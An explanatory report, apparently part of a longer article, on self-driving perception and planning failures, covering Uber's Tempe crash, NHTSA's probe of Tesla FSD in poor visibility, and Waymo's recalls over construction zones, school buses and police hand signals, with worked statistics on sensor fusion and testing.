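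The crash is weaker evidence about cameras than about driving systems as a whole. Every label in the published timeline came from radar or lidar. The cameras contributed data to the combined classification, but the timeline doesn't separate their effect. In the recordings from the car's forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but people could see much further on that road. Four nights later, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres. The problem of changing labels could still arise with any sensor if the software that predicts movement depends on the label.

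### Uber's changes and a second run

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road anywhere.
- It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even if that would only reduce the speed of an impact. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
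- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.
- Each car had two operators, and a camera triggered a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

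This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on an event its engineers had already studied. Because the new software also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, the test cannot show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough with the old labels. A single event also cannot show how often the software brakes for no reason. Uber reported that without action suppression, false alarms did not increase, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance of a car at 45 mph, so the software has more time to confirm that a hazard is real.

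*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that a Cruise robotaxi also had unstable labels, classifying a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before it hit her in 2023. Developers can make stability an explicit requirement. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which cites the Tempe crash, gives an example rule that each new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. Uber's system would have failed both this rule and a looser version that requires the right class in at least four of every five frames. Standard accuracy measures do not capture stability, so Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, propose a score for how steady a detector's confidence and its estimates of an object's position, size and heading are over time.

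In Uber's software, a new label erased the track, but tracking can also be used to make labels more stable. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) linked detections of the same animal across video frames and used the whole sequence to choose its species. In one night video, a classifier that judged each frame separately briefly labelled a rabbit as a swan and a cat. Linking the frames suppressed such errors and raised macro F1 by up to 5% without retraining the classifier.

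Another approach makes prediction less dependent on separate objects. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) describes a system that estimates how likely each part of the road is to be occupied, now and in the near future, and uses those estimates to plan the car's path. Detectors usually discard objects whose confidence is below a threshold, but this system also accounts for unlikely objects. It still relies on labels, because it estimates occupancy separately for vehicles, bicyclists and pedestrians. *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self-Driving* (2023) describes a system that also predicts how occupied areas will move, without first detecting objects. Its predictions were more accurate than those of object-based methods in both city and highway driving. Such a system could in principle have predicted that something was moving across the road in Tempe without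 classifying it as a bicycle or a person.

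## Tesla's camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects the road ahead with cameras alone, so it has no other sensor to fall back on when glare, fog or dust blinds them. Uber's test car also had radar and lidar, but its software made poor use of what the sensors detected. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

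When visibility is poor, FSD relies on degradation detection, software that checks whether the cameras still have a clear enough view and warns the driver if they don't. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether this software works. It has raised concerns but has not found a defect.

### Nine crashes and an open investigation

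NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. About 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, and the toll was still one death and one injury. NHTSA's summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the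 crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not say the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

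Nine crashes can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than a human driver in the same conditions, because people also crash in fog and glare. NHTSA also believes such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Among other things, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage with and without FSD, which would help to estimate crash rates. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, but the title alone is poor evidence of the document's conclusions.

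Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight answers, including the one on "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a closure of the investigation. The answers may never be published in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response.

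### What the camera fails to record

Fog droplets and dust grains scatter light. They deflect some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they deflect light from the sun, sky or headlights into the camera. Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, uses a standard formula for this effect in murky water, which also applies to fog and dust:

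recorded brightness = J × t + A × (1 − t)

J is the object's brightness in clear conditions, t is the share of its light that reaches the camera, and A is the brightness of the fog. The share t shrinks exponentially with distance. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which t is 5%. At twice that distance, t is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Suppose that in clear air a camera pixel collects 2,000 photons from a road surface and 1,000 from a dark car, and that it would collect 8,000 from dense fog alone. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by about √N. Averaging over all the pixels that show the car reduces this variation.

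| | Clear air | Fog, at the limit of visibility | Fog, at twice that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photons from the road | 2,000 | 7,700 | 7,985 |
| Photons from the car | 1,000 | 7,650 | 7,982.5 |
| Difference | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Random variation in one pixel | 45 | 88 | 89 |
| Variation after averaging over the car | 4 (100 pixels) | 9 (100 pixels) | 18 (25 pixels) |

At the limit of visibility, the difference between a car and its background is smaller than the noise in any single pixel, but good software could still detect the car by averaging 100 pixels. At twice that distance, the difference is much smaller than the noise even after averaging, so the camera would record practically the same picture with or without the car.

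If a camera image is equally likely whether or not a car is there, then by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds that a car is there. Software can sharpen the image, and an image generator could even draw a car in it, but that car would be based on the generator's training data rather than on what is on the road.

Glare can add a bright veil to the image, much as fog does, when sunlight scatters in the lens or on a dirty windscreen. It can also saturate pixels. If each pixel can record at most 10,000 photons and the glare supplies 50,000, pixels showing the road and pixels showing a car all read 10,000. Cutting the exposure to a tenth would give 5,200 for the road and 5,100 for the car, a difference that software could detect by averaging. But it would also reduce the light recorded from shaded parts of the scene, which could hide another object there.

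Tesla said in April 2025 that it had solved the problem of glare with "direct photon-counting". NHTSA has asked for a technical description. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings rather than a picture processed for human eyes. That could help, because ordinary processing often reduces brightness to 256 levels, which would shrink the table's 50-photon difference to about one level. However, the variation in the table comes from the light itself, so even a perfect photon counter could not find the more distant car. It also could not recover detail from a full pixel.

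### From a blinded camera to a braking driver

If the cameras can't see, the driver has to take over, and this takes time. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long each step takes:

1. From the moment an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises that it may impair the cameras.
2. From recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage.
3. From recognition to the first alert to the driver.
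4. From the alert to disengagement.

It also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers before it disengages, how quickly drivers react, and how long before each crash the last visibility alert came.

Tesla's times are not public, so this example uses invented ones. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and is 250 metres from a stationary truck when low sun blinds its cameras. A driver who was watching the road with the visor down could see the truck. Braking hard at 7 m/s², the car would stop in 64 metres. In the last row, the car also slows itself at 2 m/s² from the moment it detects the glare.

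| | Glare to detection | Detection to alert | Alert to braking | Distance before hard braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is quick | 2 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 150 m | Stops 36 m short |
| Driver is slow to notice the alert | 2 s | 0.5 s | 4 s | 195 m | Hits truck at 41 km/h |
| System is slow to detect the glare | 5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 240 m | Hits truck at 99 km/h |
| Slow detection, but the car slows itself | 5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 231 m | Hits truck at 63 km/h |

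A missed car is hard to notice because the detector gives the same output as it would for an empty road. In Alam's underwater study, a standard detector found only 2% of objects in extremely damaged images, down from 51% in clean ones, but 80% of the objects it reported were real. Checking its confidence in those reports might therefore not have revealed the problem. Better warning signs would include faded lane markings, large areas of saturated pixels, or a vehicle that disappears from a lane it had no time to leave.

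Degradation detection is a form of abstention, and setting its threshold involves the same trade-off as in the eye-screening system. A sensitive setting would warn drivers on many sunny evenings when FSD could have handled the glare, and they might learn to ignore the warnings. NHTSA has asked how often Tesla's detector is right and wrong, and whether changes to reduce unnecessary braking have made it miss more real hazards.

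In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. The company may have wanted to make minor warnings less intrusive, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' responses.

The last step depends on how closely the driver is watching. Automation complacency is a risk, as it was in Uber's test cars, and NHTSA has asked whether Tesla's publicity makes FSD seem more capable than it is. Its request lists 15 examples, including a post in which Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November 2026 in which Tesla announced less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, where the car travels farther while a driver is looking away.

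An inattentive driver may not respond. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed motorway in California. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. They have not confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no evidence that poor visibility played a part.

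In fog, even an attentive driver may see little further than the cameras. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with only 50 metres of visibility can't stop in time for a stationary vehicle, because braking alone takes 64 metres. It therefore has to slow down before anything appears. Tesla's November release notes also mention improved speed handling in bad weather, but give no figures.

### The dispute over radar and lidar

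Tesla began to drop radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Musk added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article with AI-generated text, Musk also argued that conflicting sensors confuse the system and create more risk than a single type of sensor.

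Tesla also argues that its cars learn from an enormous amount of driving. One of the posts on NHTSA's list claims that the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, as much as one person drives in a lifetime, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, however rare.

Fleet data helps with unusual scenes that the cameras can see clearly, such as a mattress on the road. It can also teach a system to recognise fog and slow down, but it can't restore light that never reached the sensor. The data is useful only if Tesla can find the relevant scenes in it, and Tesla's difficulty in identifying crashes suggests this was not always easy. The comparison with people has a similar weakness, since people often crash in fog for the same reason that cameras fail.

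Radar waves are millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog and most dust with little loss. Jalopnik is too generous in claiming the same for lidar, which works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but fog and dust scatter that light as they scatter sunlight. The usual automotive radar gives a coarse picture and can struggle to distinguish a stopped car from a sign above the road. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises Electrek's reporting, says Musk wrote privately that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available.

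Radar could also help a car detect when a sensor is degraded. If radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead where the cameras show an empty lane, one of the two is wrong, and the car can slow down while it determines which. A car that has only cameras facing that direction can't make this comparison when glare blinds them all.

### When a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. A standard method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a truck is 50 metres away in clear weather, when the camera's typical error is 2 metres and the radar's is 1 metre. The camera then gets a weight of 20% and the radar 80%, and the combined estimate is better than either alone.

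In fog, the camera estimates that the truck is 90 metres away. If the software keeps the old weights, its combined estimate is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 metres, which is worse than the radar's estimate of 50 metres. If it detects that the camera's typical error has grown to 20 metres, the camera's weight falls from 20% to 0.25% and the combined estimate is 50.1 metres. Musk's objection to conflicting sensors is therefore valid for a system with fixed weights, but much weaker for one that can detect which sensor has deteriorated.

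Deciding whether to brake is harder than averaging two distances. A car that brakes when either sensor signals an obstacle misses fewer obstacles, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree avoids many false alarms, but it won't brake for a truck that only the radar has detected.

A second sensor also helps less when the same conditions disable both. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of vehicles and their misses are unrelated, they miss the same vehicle 1% of the time. If each still misses 10% overall, but wet snow covers both in 2% of cases and their other misses are unrelated, they miss the same vehicle about 2.7% of the time.

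Alam measured how the choice of weights affects accuracy, using a camera and a sonar on an underwater robot in a test pool. The task was to name objects of five kinds from cropped pictures and the matching sonar frames. Alam damaged the pictures at four levels of severity by dimming, tinting, clouding and blurring them, and left the sonar data unchanged. "Fixed fusion" joins the features from the two sensors and passes them to a classifier. The other two combined systems have a gate, a small network that sets the weights g for each picture:

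combined features = g_camera × camera features + g_sonar × sonar features

The two weights add up to 1. One gate was trained only on clean pictures and the other on pictures at every level of damage. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the five kinds of object. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Damage to the picture | Camera alone | Sonar alone | Fixed fusion | Gate trained on clean pictures | Gate trained on all levels |
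|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 35.8% | 64.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Moderate | 61.0% | 35.8% | 61.5% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Severe | 49.5% | 35.8% | 51.6% | 50.1% | 64.4% |
| Extreme | 46.1% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 37.5% | 61.5% |

Under extreme damage, adding sonar made two of the three combined systems worse than the camera alone. The third kept nearly all its accuracy, and its gate raised the sonar's average weight from 14% on clean pictures to 41%. The gate had no direct measure of how badly a picture was damaged and had to infer this from the features. When Alam tested each kind of damage separately at its strongest level, this system scored about ten points higher than the camera alone on cloudy or blurred pictures, but no higher on tinted ones, which still showed the shapes of objects.

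The size of the gain is uncertain. The test set was small, and Alam counts only eight objects that the camera alone got wrong and the best system got right under extreme image damage. Some of the gain may have come from training on damaged pictures rather than from the sonar, because the camera-only classifier apparently had no such training. The sonar worked perfectly throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when both sensors fail together. The experiment also used sonar in a pool, so its results may not carry over to radar on a motorway.

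The study still supports Tesla's concern that a second sensor can make a system worse, but it also suggests that training can solve the problem. For a car, that training would need camera images paired with radar recordings from fog, glare and dust, and cars without radar can't collect those recordings.

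## Waymo's robotaxis at closed lanes, school buses and police hand signals

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. Its cars have radar and lidar as well as cameras, so they have another source of information in fog and glare, which Tesla's cars lack. They have still driven into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses, and one moved and was in a collision after a police officer had signalled it to stop. No published account attributes any of these incidents to a blinded sensor.

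Waymo has to report recalls to NHTSA even when the repair is a software update. The reports contain the company's own account of what went wrong and are the best public evidence on these failures.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in.

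Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses Waymo's next recall filing, 26E086, to count eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

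California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

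Waymo listed 13 events between 11 April and 18 May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November. These counts don't show whether the June update helped, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed. If they passed three times as many in the autumn period as in the spring one, the failure rate would have fallen by more than half.

### Perception or planning

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its June filing. It said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and either can cause a car to drive between the cones in the same way.

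Suppose the software compares two options and takes the cheaper. Staying in a lane with a hazard ahead has a cost of 10. The cost of moving between the cones is

P(lane is closed) × cost of entering a closed lane

A robotaxi may enter a closed lane because its software doesn't recognize the closure or because the software's penalty for entering is too low. If the penalty is 100 but the software gives the lane only a 5% chance of being closed, the expected penalty is 5. The expected penalty is also 5 if the software is certain that the lane is closed but a developer set the penalty at 5, so the car enters in both cases. Waymo's update changed both the recognition and the penalty, so the cause can't be inferred from the update. It might be possible to infer it from the probabilities in the cars' logs, but they are not public.

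Recognising a closed lane is also harder than detecting cones. A row of cones, a sign and a parked work truck together show that a lane is closed, but the gaps between cones can be wide enough for a car. A system could detect every cone accurately and still treat the lane behind them as open.

Another Waymo recall more clearly involved a fault in the cars' response, which better detection alone would not have fixed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that its cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, and then slow down without stopping.

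### An officer hidden by passing traffic

The second November recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises the filing. An officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

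A system that handles this correctly has to distinguish "I looked and the officer is gone" from "I couldn't look". Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose the detector never reports an officer who isn't there. After each frame in which it finds nobody, the odds that the officer is still in place become

new odds = old odds × (1 − v × d)

Here v is the probability that the officer's position is in view, and d is the probability that the detector finds an officer who is in view. If d is 95% and the view is clear, each empty frame divides the odds by 20. If a truck blocks the view completely, v is 0 and the odds stay the same.

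In the table, the belief that the officer is there starts at 99%. A truck then blocks the view, but the first system wrongly treats the view as clear.

| Frames with no officer detected | Belief if the software ignores the truck | Belief if it accounts for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 83% | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | 99% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |

At 30 frames a second, the first system has dismissed the officer after a tenth of a second.

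The second system also needs to become less sure over time that a hidden officer is still there, or it would wait forever for one who had walked away behind the truck. If an officer has a 1% chance of leaving in any second, the system's belief that the officer is present falls from 99% to 94% after five hidden seconds and to 54% after a minute. Once the truck has passed, v returns to 1. Three frames with no officer detected then lower a belief of 94% to 0.2%, and the car can go. In practice, the car should look for longer, because a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next.

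A robotaxi needs to store an officer's signal as well as the officer's position. Uber's system in Tempe lost a pedestrian's tracking history whenever her label changed, and a system could similarly keep an officer's position but lose the gesture. Both TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* conclude that Waymo's car did not store the signal. That is plausible, but the events as they summarise them would also fit a planner that stored the signal and let an apparently empty junction override it.

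Memory would not have helped if the car's sensors had never detected the other vehicle. For such hazards, software has to assume that something may be behind an obstruction and set the car's speed accordingly. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation.

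Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision.

### School buses before and after the fix

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars stopped for these buses and then drove on. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

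This was a failure of prediction and planning, since the car had already responded to the bus. It also shows that changing one part of the software can make a feature hazardous when it had not caused such trouble before. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it described a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its left side while students were getting off.

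Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service. The Austin school district eventually documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

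In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose cars passed 20 buses illegally in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came afterwards, but the weekly number fell from 2.5 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. The timing does show that the fix did not end the problem. Waymo's point about citations is weaker than it sounds,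 since a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and reports it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident with a different immediate cause. On the clear, dry morning of 12 January in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

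The car had deferred to a person, as a well-designed system should, but the person answered wrongly. A safer design would combine the person's answer with the car's own evidence. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If an assistant answers "No", the odds that the signals are active are 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1. This leaves a 32% chance that the signals are active and children are boarding, which is far too high for the car to proceed.

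The November 2025 fix stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over the duty to wait, but it could not prevent a mistake by a remote assistant. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating whether other later incidents had the same cause.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo bases its main safety argument on crash rates. Analysts estimate how many crashes of a given severity human drivers would have had over the same distance and compare that with the number Waymo had. For example, if human drivers had 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, they would have 20 in 100 million miles, and a fleet with one serious crash over that distance would have 95% fewer.

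Rivers reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, gives an earlier figure of twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles was falling.

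Such percentages are uncertain when the number of crashes is small. In the example with one crash where 20 were expected, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 72% to 99.9%.

The human crash rate used in the comparison is open to more serious criticism. Police records miss many minor crashes, so analysts have to scale the rate up, and the result depends on how much they do so. This matters less for serious crashes, which police usually record. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in an old car without automatic braking. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with a sober professional driver in a modern car.

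A fleet average can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Suppose people would have 19 serious crashes over 95 million miles of city streets and 0.5 over five million miles of freeway. A robotaxi fleet that had one crash on each would have about 90% fewer crashes overall but twice as many as people on freeways. (With a single freeway crash, nobody could tell whether that was more than bad luck.)

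Most of the failures in the recalls would not appear in these statistics. A car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone adds miles to the total but no crashes. Waymo's figures are therefore reasonable evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where the cars mostly drive, but they show little about how the cars handle closures and school buses.

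A fair test of those scenes would compare Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers. People break the school-bus rule too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo says its safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but its filing doesn't give the rate.

### How many miles without a failure

A large fleet meets rare scenes regularly. Suppose a scene occurs once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 830 years. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by October 2025, according to NHTSA, so they would meet it about every five weeks.

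The same arithmetic limits what a developer can establish before release. If failures are independent and occur at a rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that

r < 3/n

This is the rule of three. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to support three claims.

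| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 1.5 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10 million miles | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| Below 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million | nearly 3 years |

The rate in the last row is close to the rate of deaths on US roads, which is slightly above one per 100 million miles. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs 470 million miles.

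Waymo replaced its software release of 20 August 2025 after 11 weeks, before the fleet could drive enough miles to rule out rare failures. Even if every car had run that release throughout and nothing had gone wrong, the 22 million miles driven in that time would have supported only a claim of less than one failure in about seven million miles. Miles driven on earlier software are still relevant when an update is small, but the August release shows that changing one component can create a failure that those miles would not have revealed.

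Miles can also be the wrong unit. Seven cars drove into construction on the same day, 18 May, so their failures were probably not independent. Counting different closures makes more sense. Passing 300 different closures correctly would support a claim that a fleet's failure rate is below 1% per closure, but ten cars passing the same 30 closures would not.

### Simulating rare scenes

A simulator lets a developer test a rare scene without waiting for it to happen again. The usual procedure starts from a recording:

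1. Rebuild the road, the vehicles and the people from the sensor data.
2. Replace the old driving software with the new version and run the scene again.
3. Vary the details, such as how long a truck hides the officer or how far apart the cones stand.
4. Multiply the failure rate in each kind of scene by how often that scene occurs on the road, and add up the results.

If cross-traffic hides a signalling officer once in 10 million miles, and the software fails in 20 of 10,000 simulated versions of that encounter (0.2%), it would fail this way once in five billion miles. No fleet could measure a rate that low by driving.

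The result depends on both input numbers. If the scene is ten times more common than estimated, the failure rate is ten times as high. The total also omits any scene that nobody thought to include. Ten thousand versions of one closure test only the details that the developer varied, so a fix could pass them all and still fail at a closure with a different layout.

Other road users must also behave realistically. In a plain replay, they repeat their recorded movements even if the new software makes the car drive differently. If the car stops earlier than it did in the recording, a truck may drive straight through it.

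Many simulators save computing time by giving the driving software a list of objects instead of raw sensor data. These simulators can test whether a planner stays out of a lane already labelled as closed, but not whether the perception software would recognise the closure. MonoRace's simulator had the same limitation. While the cause of the closed-lane incidents is uncertain, a developer would have to simulate the sensors too.

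### A standard for hazards without a malfunction

Traditional vehicle safety engineering deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 26262, the main international standard for electronic systems in cars, covers the hazards these faults cause. In the Waymo cases, no part is known to have broken, and the system's behavior resulted from a design that was inadequate for the scene. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

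The standard sorts scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. An officer hidden by cross-traffic was presumably an unknown hazard, or an underestimated one, until the collision in May 2026. Waymo could then reproduce the scene and test an update on it.

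ISO 21448 requires developers to define an acceptable level of risk and justify it with evidence, rather than setting one failure rate for every system. Developers therefore face the difficulties of counting miles and simulating scenes again. A software update can also make a previously safe scene hazardous, as the August 2025 release did with stopped school buses, so developers need to repeat the analysis when the software changes.

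### Restricting where and when the cars drive

A developer that can't yet fix a hazard can keep its cars away from it by narrowing their operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. Removing freeways from that domain protects construction workers there immediately, even before anyone knows whether perception or planning failed. Waymo used the same approach for floods. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall, it noted that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, before it had a permanent remedy.

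The method works best when the places or times to avoid are known in advance. Freeways stay in the same place, and planned closures can be added to the map the day before. School buses run at known times. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during those times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Weather limits are harder to apply because a street can flood before a forecast changes.

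Some hazards can't be avoided by limiting where the cars drive. Police may direct traffic by hand at any junction after a crash or a power cut, so only taking the cars off the road would reliably avoid hand signals. The software has to handle those scenes, or the car has to stop safely and get help.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. A trip that avoids the freeway takes longer and passes more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo also stops gathering driverless experience of the conditions it needs to master. It told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it record closures with a person there to intervene. California's DMV will lift its ban only when Waymo has shown that its corrections work. Eleven incidents in six weeks showed that the June update was inadequate. But by the rule of three, showing that the next update fails at fewer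 than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different closures without an error.
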